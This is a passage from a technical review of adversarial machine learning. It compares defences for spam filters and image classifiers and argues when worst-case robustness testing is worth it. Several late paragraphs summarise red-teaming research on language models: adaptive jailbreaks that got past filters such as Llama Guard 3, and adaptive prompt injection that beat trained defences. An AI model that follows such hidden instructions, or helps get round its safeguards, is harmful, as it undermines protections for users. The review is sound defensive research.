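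A prediction game also requires the defender to know the attacker's cost function exactly. When the two sides move at the same time, the attacker must know the defender's as well. The game then assumes what game theorists call common knowledge, in which each side knows the other's aims, knows that the other knows, and so on. This is an odd assumption to make about a spammer who hides what he is doing.

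*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) relaxes the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's costs. It does so for regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. In a Bayesian game, the attacker may be one of several types with different costs, and the defender knows only how likely each type is. However, the usual solution assumes that these probabilities are common knowledge. The designer of a spam filter may be unsure how much spam earns, but the spammer is still assumed to know exactly how likely the designer thinks each possibility is.

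Adversarial risk analysis, the approach that Rios Insua and colleagues favour, takes only the defender's point of view and doesn't look for an equilibrium. The defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want, what his attacks might cost and what he might believe about the classifier, and uses them to predict what he will do. The attacker doesn't have to agree with these probabilities or even know that they exist.

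### A spam filter that guesses what the spammer did

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, applied this to spam. Their starting point is naive Bayes, a simple classifier that estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The spammer can add a word that is common in legitimate mail. The filter proceeds in four steps:

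1. It lists the messages that the spammer could have started from to produce the one it has received.
2. It draws many imaginary spammers, each with gains, costs and expectations taken at random from the defender's probabilities.
3. It works out the best attack for each of them. The share who would turn message $x$ into the received message $x'$ is its estimate of the probability $P(x \to x')$.
4. It calls the message spam if spam is the more likely explanation, counting all possible origins.

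If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the last step is the comparison

$$p(\text{spam})\sum_{x} P(x\to x')\,p(x\mid\text{spam}) \;>\; p(\text{legitimate})\,p(x'\mid\text{legitimate}).$$

Legitimate mail has no sum because nobody alters it.

To see how the defender's beliefs affect the filter, suppose half of all mail is spam and the filter looks for only two words, "pills" and "meeting". Both words appear in 0.1% of original spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail, so an ordinary filter lets messages with both through. But another 4% of original spam contains "pills" alone. If a fraction $q$ of the spammers sending those messages would add "meeting", the share of spam containing both words rises to $0.1\% + 4\%\times q$. When $q$ is above 10%, this share exceeds 0.5%, and the filter should block messages with both words. The defender's estimate of $q$ can therefore be quite wrong and still lead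 to the right decision, as long as the estimate and the true value are on the same side of 10%.

The same belief makes the filter more lenient towards messages that contain only "pills". If these make up 4% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, an ordinary filter blocks them. A defender who thinks that 90% of these spammers would have added "meeting" expects only 0.4% of spam to contain "pills" alone, and so lets the messages through. This is correct if spammers add the word as often as the defender believes, but if most of them don't, a lot of unaltered spam gets in.

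Naveiro and colleagues tested the filter on 4,601 e-mails, each represented by which of 54 words it contained. The simulated spammer could add one word to each spam message. They repeated the experiment 100 times, with a different split into training and test data each time.

| Filter and test mail | Accuracy | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, unaltered | 88.6% | 19% | 6.8% |
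| Naive Bayes, attacked | 76.1% | 50% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial risk analysis, attacked | 91.9% | 17.7% | 1.9% |

(The papers print 68.0% where the table has 6.8%. That must be a misprint, because a filter that blocked two thirds of legitimate mail couldn't be 88.6% accurate on this collection.)

When the attacker added two words, naive Bayes missed all the spam in two other collections, Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam. On Enron-Spam, adversarial risk analysis missed 30.5% of the spam and had an accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 53.4% for naive Bayes. On Ling-Spam, it missed 5.7% and had an accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 80.0% for naive Bayes.

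In the main experiment, the new filter was more accurate on attacked mail than naive Bayes was on unaltered mail. Naveiro and colleagues suggest that preparing for an attacker acts as a regulariser, which stops a classifier from relying too much on quirks of its training data. Their other explanation, illustrated by the "pills" example, is that the filter is designed for spammers who disguise their messages, so it rarely blocks legitimate mail that looks like undisguised spam. This works because the simulated spammers nearly always attack. Naveiro and colleagues report the filter's accuracy only on attacked mail, so their results don't show whether it would lose accuracy on a day without attacks.

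The defender also knew a lot about the spammer. In the simulation, getting a message through was worth 5 to the spammer and adding a word cost 0.5. The defender believed that the gain was 5, give or take about 0.1, and that the cost was between 0.4 and 0.6. A separate test made the defender's beliefs less accurate only about how likely the spammer thought a given message was to be caught. The filter's accuracy stayed above 87% in every combination tried. A filter that treated the defender's guess about this likelihood as certain did about as well when the guess was right, and worse when it was far off. The test did not vary the gains or costs, and the defender always knew how many words the spammer could add.

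The spammer's expectations are also the hardest thing to estimate, because he chooses his words according to what he thinks the filter will block, which depends on what he thinks the filter's designer believes about him, and so on. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender models this chain only as far as she has information, then uses a deliberately vague distribution for the rest. This avoids assuming common knowledge, but the defender has to provide a full set of probabilities, where a prediction game needs one cost function.

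The approach also requires a lot of computation. With 54 words and no limit on changes, a message could have about 18 quadrillion different origins, and the filter has to simulate many spammers for each. Limiting the spammer to changing one or two words makes this manageable, as does checking only a random sample of the possible origins. With half of them, accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 90.5%. A greater limitation is that the method requires the probability of each message among spam and among legitimate mail, which naive Bayes provides but an ordinary image classifier does not. In 2020, Rios Insua and colleagues described an extension to classifiers of that kind as work in progress.

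### How rational is the attacker?

Adversarial risk analysis allows for uncertainty about the attacker's aims, but assumes that he pursues them perfectly. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, August 2026) studies a defender who may be wrong about both the attacker's aims and how well he pursues them. The defender places decoys in a computer network to trap intruders, rather than training a classifier. The intruder knows how likely each machine is to be a decoy before he picks a target.

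Instead of always choosing the best target, their attacker chooses target $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}},$$

where $U_j$ is his expected gain and $\lambda$ measures how rational he is. At $\lambda = 0$ he picks at random. If two targets are worth 10 and 9 to him, he picks the better one 62% of the time at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 88% of the time at $\lambda = 2$. As $\lambda$ grows, he approaches the perfectly rational attacker of the standard model.

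A less rational attacker can do more damage than a perfectly rational one. In a network of eight machines, the defender's best result was −48.94 against a perfectly rational attacker and −51.19 against one with $\lambda = 0.5$. A perfectly rational attacker is certain to be the worst case only if his gain is the defender's loss. Otherwise, the defender can steer him towards targets that do less damage, while a less rational attacker may hit something vital by mistake. Similarly, someone attacking an image classifier may want "yield" but accidentally produce "speed limit", the more harmful error.

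Most of the benefit that Rahman and colleagues found came from how the attacker chooses between equally attractive targets. In their network of 16 machines, the standard plan makes five targets equally attractive and assumes that the attacker will choose the one that is best for the defender, which would make the plan worth −76.92. An attacker who chooses among the five at random lowers that to about −77.45. A plan that allows for an imperfect attacker was better in all 36 combinations of assumed and true rationality, but only by 0.03 to 0.49 points. When the machines' weaknesses were scored differently, the tied targets differed much more in value to the defender, and the standard plan was worth about −80 instead of the predicted −63. Rahman and colleagues also claim improvements of 46% to 175% across 25 variations of the game, which is hard to reconcile with either set of figures.

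They then tested a plan designed for $\lambda = 2$ against 18 attackers, many of whom followed other decision rules. It did better than the standard plan against 12 and about equally well against two. It did worse than the standard plan, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against the other four, who usually or always chose the target that looked best to them.

Strategic training also assumes that an attacker with nothing to gain leaves the input alone. If an attacker values "yield" and "speed limit" equally, a defender who cares about accidents needs a second assumption, about which label he'll choose, because the two errors do different amounts of harm. Assuming that he'll choose the milder error would repeat the standard plan's mistake. A cautious defender assumes the more harmful one, which requires a utility matrix for the attacker and a cost matrix for the defender.

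## Can the worst case be softened without knowing what the attacker wants?

A defender who can't estimate an attacker's aims, costs or beliefs can still make adversarial training less severe. The defender can ignore rare perturbations, train against weaker attacks, define robust error differently, or have an ordinary network share the decisions with a robust one. All of these methods still assume that any wrong prediction satisfies the attacker.

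### Resisting most perturbations instead of all

In standard adversarial training, one harmful change within the perturbation set is enough to count against the classifier, however unusual that change is. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, ask for resistance to most perturbations instead. (Robey later co-wrote the paper on BETA.) They draw perturbations at random, usually uniformly from the norm ball, and set a tolerance $\rho$. An input counts as an error only if more than a fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations lead to a wrong prediction:

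$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big(h_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y\big) > \rho\,\Big].$$

Suppose a network misclassifies a photograph of a dog under 1% of the allowed changes. The photograph fails the worst-case test because at least one change causes an error. It passes at a tolerance of 5% but fails at a tolerance of 0.5%.

This objective is an error count, so training needs a smoother substitute. Imagine 100 perturbations of the photograph, of which one has a loss of 6, four have a loss of 2 and 95 have a loss of 0.1. Standard adversarial training lowers the maximum, 6. With a tolerance of 5%, the defender may discard the five highest losses, which leaves a maximum of 0.1. That value is hard to minimise directly, so Robey and colleagues use an upper bound from finance, the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst 5%, here $(6 + 4\times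 2)/5 = 2.8$. Their algorithm draws random perturbations of each image, estimates the cut-off and lowers the losses above it. But the worst perturbation in a random sample usually has a far lower loss than one found by gradient search.

They proved that this kind of robustness can add almost no error when the data has many dimensions. For two normally distributed classes with equal noise in all $d$ directions, the gap between the best probabilistic error and the best clean error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any tolerance above zero. The gap doesn't shrink at a tolerance of zero, which is the worst case.

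With 3,072 features and a Euclidean budget, only 1% of random perturbations move an input towards a linear classifier's boundary by more than 4.2% of the budget, while an attacker can use all of it. For a linear classifier, resisting 99% of random perturbations is therefore the same as resisting an attacker with 4.2% of the budget. Meeting this guarantee reduces clean accuracy only slightly because the guarantee is weak. If the two classes are equally common, the same classifier is best for clean accuracy, probabilistic robustness and the worst case in this problem, so the theorem doesn't show that a tolerance recovers clean accuracy.

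Robey and colleagues also constructed problems in which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to $\log_2(1/\rho)$, while learning with a tolerance of $\rho$ needs only a constant number. For a tolerance of 0.1%, that logarithm is about 10, so the saving is modest unless the tolerance is extremely small.

On CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 8/255, they got the following results.

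| Training method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Correct under at least 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Standard adversarial | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

The probabilistic method recovered nearly all the clean accuracy and had the best result under random changes, but it lost all its resistance to PGD. The adversarially trained network withstood random changes on almost every image that it classified correctly when unchanged. It came second in the last column because it classified fewer unchanged images correctly.

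### Which images should count?

That difference explains an apparent contradiction with later results. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and concluded that adversarial training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it. They count only images that the network classifies correctly when unchanged, while Robey and colleagues count all test images. The table shows PRBench results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column multiplies the pass rate by clean accuracy to give the share of all images that the network classifies correctly both with and without noise.

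| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct images that pass at 1% tolerance | All images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Standard adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% |

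Adversarial training beats ordinary training in the fourth column and loses to it in the fifth. The fifth column is the relevant one for a defender who worries only about small random changes, and adding random noise to the training images does best there. Adversarial training becomes the better choice when the noise is much stronger. At a noise level of 0.12, almost four times the usual attack budget, the adversarially trained network is right on 94.9% of noisy versions of the images it classifies correctly without noise, against 70.5% for the noise-trained network. That difference more than makes up for the adversarially trained network's lower clean accuracy.

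Robey and colleagues say their method, which uses the conditional value at risk, takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. In the tests reported in the table, however, it took 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD training.

AT-PR, a 2025 method, still searches for harmful changes. It runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the altered image surrounded by the largest region in which every change causes an error. Compared with standard adversarial training, it gained 2.5 points of clean accuracy, lost 2.3 points under AutoAttack, and took more than five times the computing time.

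### Who benefits from a tolerance?

An attacker who can compute gradients will find the 1% of changes that are allowed to fool the classifier, as the adversarial accuracy of 0.7% shows. If 1% of random changes work, even an attacker who guesses has a 50% chance of success after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after about 300. At a tolerance of 5%, he has a 50% chance after 14 attempts. A tolerance therefore offers little security where an attacker can easily test many changes.

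Tolerating a small failure rate makes more sense when nobody is searching for the failures. Dust on a lens, sensor noise and image compression aren't chosen to exploit a classifier's weak points, so a failure rate of 1% may be acceptable. A car that photographs the same sign many times can correct an occasional misreading by majority vote, as long as the errors in different frames are mostly independent. But a sticker that an attacker has tested could cause the same error in every frame. A tolerance may also help against an attacker who gets a single attempt and can't practise.

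The defender still has to guess the right kind of noise, so misspecification is possible even without an attacker. At a noise level of 0.12, the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on uniform noise classified 70.5% of images correctly under uniform noise, but only 49.3% under Gaussian noise (again counting only images it classified correctly without noise). The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell much less, from 94.9% to 91.5%.

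### Between the average and the worst case

A tolerance ignores the worst perturbations entirely. A year before it appeared, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, had proposed giving them an adjustable weight:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$ this is the average loss over random perturbations. As $q$ grows, the highest losses carry more weight, and the result approaches the maximum loss. For the dog photograph with 100 perturbations, the result is 0.24 at $q=1$, 3.79 at $q=10$ and 5.73 at $q=100$, compared with a maximum of 6.

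High powers are hard to estimate because random sampling rarely finds the harmful changes, so Rice and colleagues use a search that starts with random perturbations and gradually favours those with higher loss. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at $q=1{,}000$, random sampling gave an estimate of 1.22 and the search gave 4.99. The table shows the search's estimates, and lower losses are better.

| Training method | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Loss under PGD |
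|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Standard adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

Noise training is best at $q=1$ and $q=10$, and adversarial training is best from $q=100$ upwards, so choosing between them means choosing $q$. Robey and colleagues object that $q$ has no clear practical meaning, whereas a tolerance does. On MNIST, training with the search at $q=1{,}000$ gave a PGD loss of 1.65, compared with 7.36 for noise training and 0.27 for adversarial training. But training for an intermediate $q$ takes a lot of computation, and on CIFAR-10 Rice and colleagues found that getting good estimates during training took too much.

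*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026), the most recent attempt at a compromise, replaces PGD with a noisier search. Each step adds random noise, raises the loss and pulls the image back towards the original. Training then weights each altered image in proportion to $e^{-\beta L}$, where $L$ is its loss, so the images with the highest loss count for less.

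For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest random noise tested rose from 77.0% with PGD training to 80.6%. Clean accuracy rose from 82.0% to 82.4%, but accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%, which makes the method a poor choice for anyone who faces a real attacker. The weights probably contribute little, since with $\beta = 0.001$, the paper's example value, a loss of 5 lowers an image's weight by only 0.5%. Without the weights, accuracy under noise was still 79.8%.

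Zhang and colleagues also tested AT-PR and found that it had lower clean accuracy than standard adversarial training (80.3% against 82.0%), the reverse of the PRBench result. The disagreement isn't between rival groups, since Zhao and Khastgir co-wrote both papers and the one that introduced AT-PR. It suggests that differences of two or three points depend on details of the setup.

### Training on milder attacks

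*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced friendly adversarial training, which stops the PGD search soon after the prediction becomes wrong. This weakens the attacks used in training but keeps the worst-case test. In the linear example with three features, the input has a score of 0.7 and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.25. Changing each feature by slightly more than 0.2 flips the prediction, so a friendly attack stops there. The standard attack uses the full 0.25 and lowers the score to −0.175.

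The difference is larger for inputs near the boundary. If the score were 0.1, a friendly attack would stop after changing each feature by about 0.03, while the standard attack would push the score to −0.775. Training on such an extreme version of the input can move the boundary a long way to fit one doubtful input, and some images altered this way no longer match their labels. RAAT, which also weakens alterations near a boundary, slightly improved both clean and adversarial accuracy, so milder training attacks needn't reduce robustness within the perturbation set.

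Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) argued in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* that adversarial training also pushes the decision boundary further from the data than the budget requires. Their remedy is to add a "helper" example for each image. Suppose a change $\delta$ makes an ordinary network label a photograph $x$ of a dog "cat". The robust network learns to label $x+\delta$ "dog", as usual, but it also learns to label $x+2\delta$ "cat", which lies outside the perturbation set when $\delta$ uses the full budget. This encourages the network to place the boundary between the two points.

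Excessive margins give a network some protection against attackers who exceed 8/255. Helper examples are designed to remove those margins, and tests within that budget can't measure the lost protection.

### Changing the definition of a robust error

The conflict between accuracy and robustness partly depends on what counts as the right answer for an altered image. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang and colleagues (2022) propose replacing the original label with the class probabilities that are correct for the altered image itself. With $p(x)$ for the true class probabilities at $x$, $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's, and $D$ for the difference between them, the two versions are

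$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} D\big(p(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big] \quad\text{(standard)}$$

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} D\big(p(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big] \quad\text{(Pang and colleagues)}.$$

A network that reproduces the true probabilities everywhere has zero error under the second definition. It is also the most accurate network on unaltered images, so the conflict disappears. The second definition sensibly requires the network to answer "8" if a small change turns a handwritten 3 into an 8.

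The same definition fails badly for spam. In the example with 900 weak features, a spammer with a large enough budget can make those features look exactly like the ones of legitimate mail. Nearly all unaltered messages that look like this are legitimate, so $p(x+\delta)$ is "legitimate". The most accurate ordinary filter would therefore have a robust error of zero while letting almost all the altered spam through. The redefinition works only when the correct class depends on what an input looks like now, and not on where it came from or what it is for.

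In practice, nobody knows $p(x+\delta)$, so Pang and colleagues substitute $p(x)$. They choose a $D$ that obeys the triangle inequality, so the substitution changes the result by at most $D(p(x), p(x+\delta))$. The loss they minimise uses the original label, so their networks still resist ordinary attacks. The spam problem therefore applies more to the definition than to the networks.

### Letting an ordinary network help

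*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines two trained networks, one robust and one ordinary, without retraining either. Robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Bai, Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in networks from several research groups, including Pang and colleagues'. An ordinary network, by contrast, can be extremely confident in a wrong answer when someone has altered the image.

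The combined classifier averages the two networks' class probabilities, with weight $\alpha$ for the robust network and $1-\alpha$ for the ordinary one. Bai and colleagues first replace the ordinary network's probabilities with a 1 for its preferred class and a 0 for every other. If the networks disagree, the robust network's answer is then certain to win when its lead over its second choice exceeds

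$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.6$ the threshold is about 0.67. Suppose the ordinary network outputs "cat". If the robust network gives "dog" 0.90 and "cat" 0.05, the combined values are 0.54 for "dog" and 0.43 for "cat", so "dog" wins. If it gives "dog" 0.45 and "cat" 0.35, "cat" wins by 0.61 to 0.27. With $\alpha$ below one half, the threshold would exceed 1 and the combined answer would always be the ordinary network's.

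The method then exaggerates the differences in the robust network's confidence. It standardises the class scores, suppresses the low ones and raises the rest to a power. This widens a clear lead far more than a narrow one. With a power of 3, scores of 3 and 1 become 27 and 1, while scores of 1.5 and 1.2 become about 3.4 and 1.7. Only four numbers need tuning, including $\alpha$. Searching 512 combinations of the other three takes less than ten seconds on a laptop, once the researchers have attacked about a thousand images to see how the robust network's confidence responds.

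On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy by 7.86 percentage points over the best single robust network and lowered adversarial accuracy by 0.87. Applying those changes to the current leader's 75.2% clean and 42.7% adversarial accuracy would give about 83% and 42%. AT-PR's exchange of 2.3 points for 2.5 looks worse, though it comes from a different dataset and a smaller network. The combined classifier recovers clean accuracy without narrowing the attacker's goal, but it would remain about 13 points below the best ordinary network.

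Testing a combination like this requires an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. The ordinary network's all-or-nothing vote has no gradient, so a standard attack might fail only because it has no gradient to follow. Bai and colleagues strengthened AutoAttack to address this, and measured the loss of 0.87 points with the stronger attacks. An attacker can succeed without changing the robust network's answer, by reducing its lead to below the threshold and making the ordinary network, which is usually easy to fool, choose a wrong class. The small loss suggests that few images are vulnerable to this but not to an attack on the robust network alone. However, the designers ran these attacks themselves, and Croce and Hein's retests showed that other researchers' figures had often been too high.

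### Would real attackers use what these methods ignore?

Each method resists some attacks less than standard adversarial training does, or excludes them from its threat model. The table compares these concessions with what attackers are known to do or could easily do.

| Method | Weaker against | Would a real attacker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for rare errors | Harmful changes that random sampling seldom finds | Yes, if he can search or guess repeatedly |
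| Friendly training | Extreme changes to images near a boundary | Possibly, but a milder change often works too |
| Helper examples | Changes larger than the budget | Yes, phishers and video pirates already make visible changes |
| Pang and colleagues' definition | Inputs altered to look like another class | Yes for spam, rarely for images that people also judge by eye |
| MixedNUTS | Changes that fool the ordinary network and make the robust one hesitate | Only if he can attack both, or good copies of them |

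Friendly training and MixedNUTS are the best of these methods, because what they give up is either of little extra use to an attacker or hard to exploit. But none of the methods takes into account which errors an attacker wants. Suppose 0.5% of the allowed changes to a stop sign make the classifier read it as "speed limit", and no change causes any other error. The sign passes at a tolerance of 1%, even if "speed limit" is the one error a saboteur wants. Strategic training for that saboteur would still protect against that error. A defender who has some idea of the harm could combine the two approaches, for example by setting a tolerance of zero for reading "stop" as "speed limit" and 5% for confusing two similar speed limits.

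## When is it better to prepare for the worst case?

Strategic training, cost matrices and tolerances for rare errors can all fail because the defender misjudged the situation. A defender who uses adversarial training doesn't have to guess the attacker's goals, so can't get them wrong. Ehrenberg and colleagues concede this, calling adversarial training "safer" than their own method for a given attack budget. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that adversarial accuracy is also a cautious estimate of how a classifier will do against real attackers, who usually know less about the classifier than a worst-case attacker would.

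### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defender usually has to choose a classifier before attackers choose how to attack it. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender would have a large advantage if the order were reversed, because the defender could train on samples of the attack. When the defender moves first, a patient attacker has time to find whatever the training left unprotected. Ehrenberg and colleagues' anti-semantic VGG network had an accuracy of 23.8% when an attacker aimed at the confusions it hadn't been trained for, compared with 46.4% for an adversarially trained VGG.

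Whether a real attacker would change his aims like this depends on what he gains from other errors. A spammer can't earn money by getting legitimate mail blocked, however easy that is. But someone who wants to cause a crash may first try to make a classifier read "stop" as "speed limit", then settle for "yield" if that is easier. Assuming a narrow goal is therefore safest when the goal follows from how the attacker makes money, and riskiest when he wants to do harm that many different errors could cause.

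Goals can also change because people put a classifier to a new use. Suppose a company trains one to sort customers' photographs by subject, and nobody gains from its errors. A year later, another department uses it to find advertisements for banned weapons, and sellers want it to mistake guns for anything else. The original utility matrix is now wrong. This risk is smaller if the defender can retrain quickly. A company can update a spam filter within a day, while a classifier built into a traffic camera may stay in use for years.

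*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) proposes a defence for language models that learns from the attacks it encounters after deployment. To show the need for it, the paper tests existing defences against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. One attack that adapts to the model's responses succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, 97.9% with Meta's filter Llama Guard 3, and 93.4% with a newer defence. The attacker wanted harmful answers throughout and changed only the method, so the experiment is a reason to prepare for new methods rather than new goals.

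### Defences that failed against stronger attacks

Many defences have looked strong only because their inventors tested them against weak attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference whose inventors claimed they could withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which deprive the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the errors he is looking for. They defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that the original papers had set for the attacker.

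One of their techniques works against defences that clean up an image before classifying it. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the classifier, the prediction is $f(g(x))$. A cleaning step that rounds pixel values, for example, has no useful gradient, so PGD gets stuck. Because the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker runs the image through $g$ as usual, then computes the gradient as if $g$ had returned it unchanged. Each step is slightly wrong, but many steps together still lead to a misclassification.

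Four of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients fell to 0% accuracy when tested on their own, and two others fell to 5% and 9%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't rely on them, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

This experience led to much stricter advice on testing. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) tell researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and design attacks specifically against it. Standard attacks with their usual settings aren't enough, because researchers developed them against earlier defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applied this approach to thirteen defences, but cautioned that some of the underlying techniques might still have merit.

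*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reported that adaptive attacks had got past more than 50 defences published at leading conferences. It doubted that researchers would expose defences for language models in the same way, because few outsiders could afford the computation. Eight months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) exposed 12 such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. In August 2026, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) required tests with attackers who know the defence, and reported the one exception.

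These failures are strong evidence against assuming that an attacker is ignorant or careless, but much weaker evidence against assuming that an attacker is selective. The image defences failed because earlier searches had missed errors, and the attackers of language models wanted particular results.

Researchers who call for strict testing also allow for attackers who want only certain errors. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, and say that a malware defender may not care about harmless programs classified as malicious. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, partly because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not matter. Strategic training fits their advice as long as its tests include attackers who know which goals the defender assumed.

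### Worst-case tests without an attacker

Some reasons for worst-case testing have nothing to do with attackers. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, so they can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A deliberate search for failures might find it. If a thorough search of the conditions the system will meet finds no failures, the system is unlikely to fail by chance. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) similarly treats adversarial error as a simpler stand-in for the worst-case behaviour of systems in high-stakes uses.

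A bad result on a worst-case test is harder to interpret than a good one. Robey and colleagues' probabilistically trained network had almost no resistance to PGD but coped well with random changes, so someone who faces only random noise would learn very little from its worst-case result.

Carlini and colleagues also use worst-case tests to compare classifiers with people. A network can match human accuracy on ordinary photographs and still do no better than guessing on altered ones that people recognise easily, which suggests that it makes decisions differently. Neither of these uses requires adversarial training, so researchers can run worst-case tests on a network and still train it for the best ordinary accuracy.

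### Attacks outside the perturbation set

A defender who trains against every attacker goal still has to assume which changes the attacker can make. Ehrenberg and colleagues point out that a network trained for one attack budget remains exposed to larger changes and to changes allowed by a different norm. Athalye and colleagues note that training on changes bounded by the maximum norm gives only limited robustness under other norms.

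Carlini and colleagues defend robustness within the norm ball as a minimum requirement. A classifier that resists small changes may still fail against realistic attacks, but one that can't resist them will almost certainly fail. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also calls this robustness necessary but not sufficient, and adds that even this restricted problem remains largely unsolved. The requirement makes most sense when an attacker can set every pixel, as in an uploaded image file.

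A defender could enlarge the perturbation set. For defences presented as general, Carlini and colleagues recommend testing rotations, shifts, common kinds of image damage and increasing amounts of noise. However, a classifier may be unable to resist one kind of change without losing resistance to another. The problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed, with one strong feature and 900 weak ones, can illustrate this conflict.

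Suppose one attacker can shift every feature by 0.2. The defender can then rely only on the strong feature, which is right 70% of the time, as before. Another attacker can change just one feature, but by up to 2, which is enough to reverse the strong feature. Against this second attacker, the defender should use the average of the weak features, which is right about 99.8% of the time even if the attacker changes one of them.

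No classifier can do well against both attackers. When the second attacker alters inputs of class $-1$, their weak features look exactly like those of class $+1$ inputs after the first attack. If he also sets the strong feature to $+1$ in 70% of cases and to $-1$ in the rest, no classifier can tell the two groups apart, although they have opposite labels. A classifier's accuracies against the two attackers then add up to at most 100%, so at least one of them is no higher than 50%, which random guessing would achieve.

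The choice may be less stark for photographs, but a defender who wants to be ready for any attack still has to decide which changes to prepare for. For language models, researchers usually allow the attacker to write anything, so defenders have no small perturbation set to search and no comparable guarantee. Defences that do well against known attacks can still fail against new ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. The defences that were strongest against fixed templates included a model trained to resist such instructions. When the attacker could observe the results and rewrite his text, attacks on these defences succeeded up to 50% of the time.

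### Minimising the worst outcome or the expected loss

Worst-case design follows the minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Adversarial training applies this rule to the alterations of each image, but averages the loss over images. The main alternative is to minimise expected loss, which is the average loss across situations, weighted by the probability of each. Minimax doesn't need these probabilities, which is an advantage when the defender can't estimate them, but it also ignores any that the defender does know.

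Ehrenberg and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show how much the choice of rule matters. The anti-semantic attacker in the table only wants the classifier to mistake animals for vehicles or vehicles for animals.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Anti-semantic attacker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Anti-semantic | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |

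Minimax favours adversarial training, whose lowest accuracy is 45.5%. It would do so even if the defender expected one attack in a million images.

Under a related rule, minimax regret, the defender measures how far each network falls behind the best one in each situation, then chooses the network whose largest gap is smallest. The adversarially trained network falls furthest behind on unaltered images, by 13.3 points, and the anti-semantic network falls furthest behind against the adversary, by 12.1 points. The defender would therefore choose the anti-semantic network, though another training run could reverse such a small difference. Still, refusing to estimate probabilities doesn't automatically commit a defender to adversarial training.

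### How common and how costly must attacks be?

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, give a general formula for the break-even share of altered inputs. If robustness lowers clean accuracy by $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ and raises adversarial accuracy by $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$, the defender should keep the ordinary classifier when that share is at most

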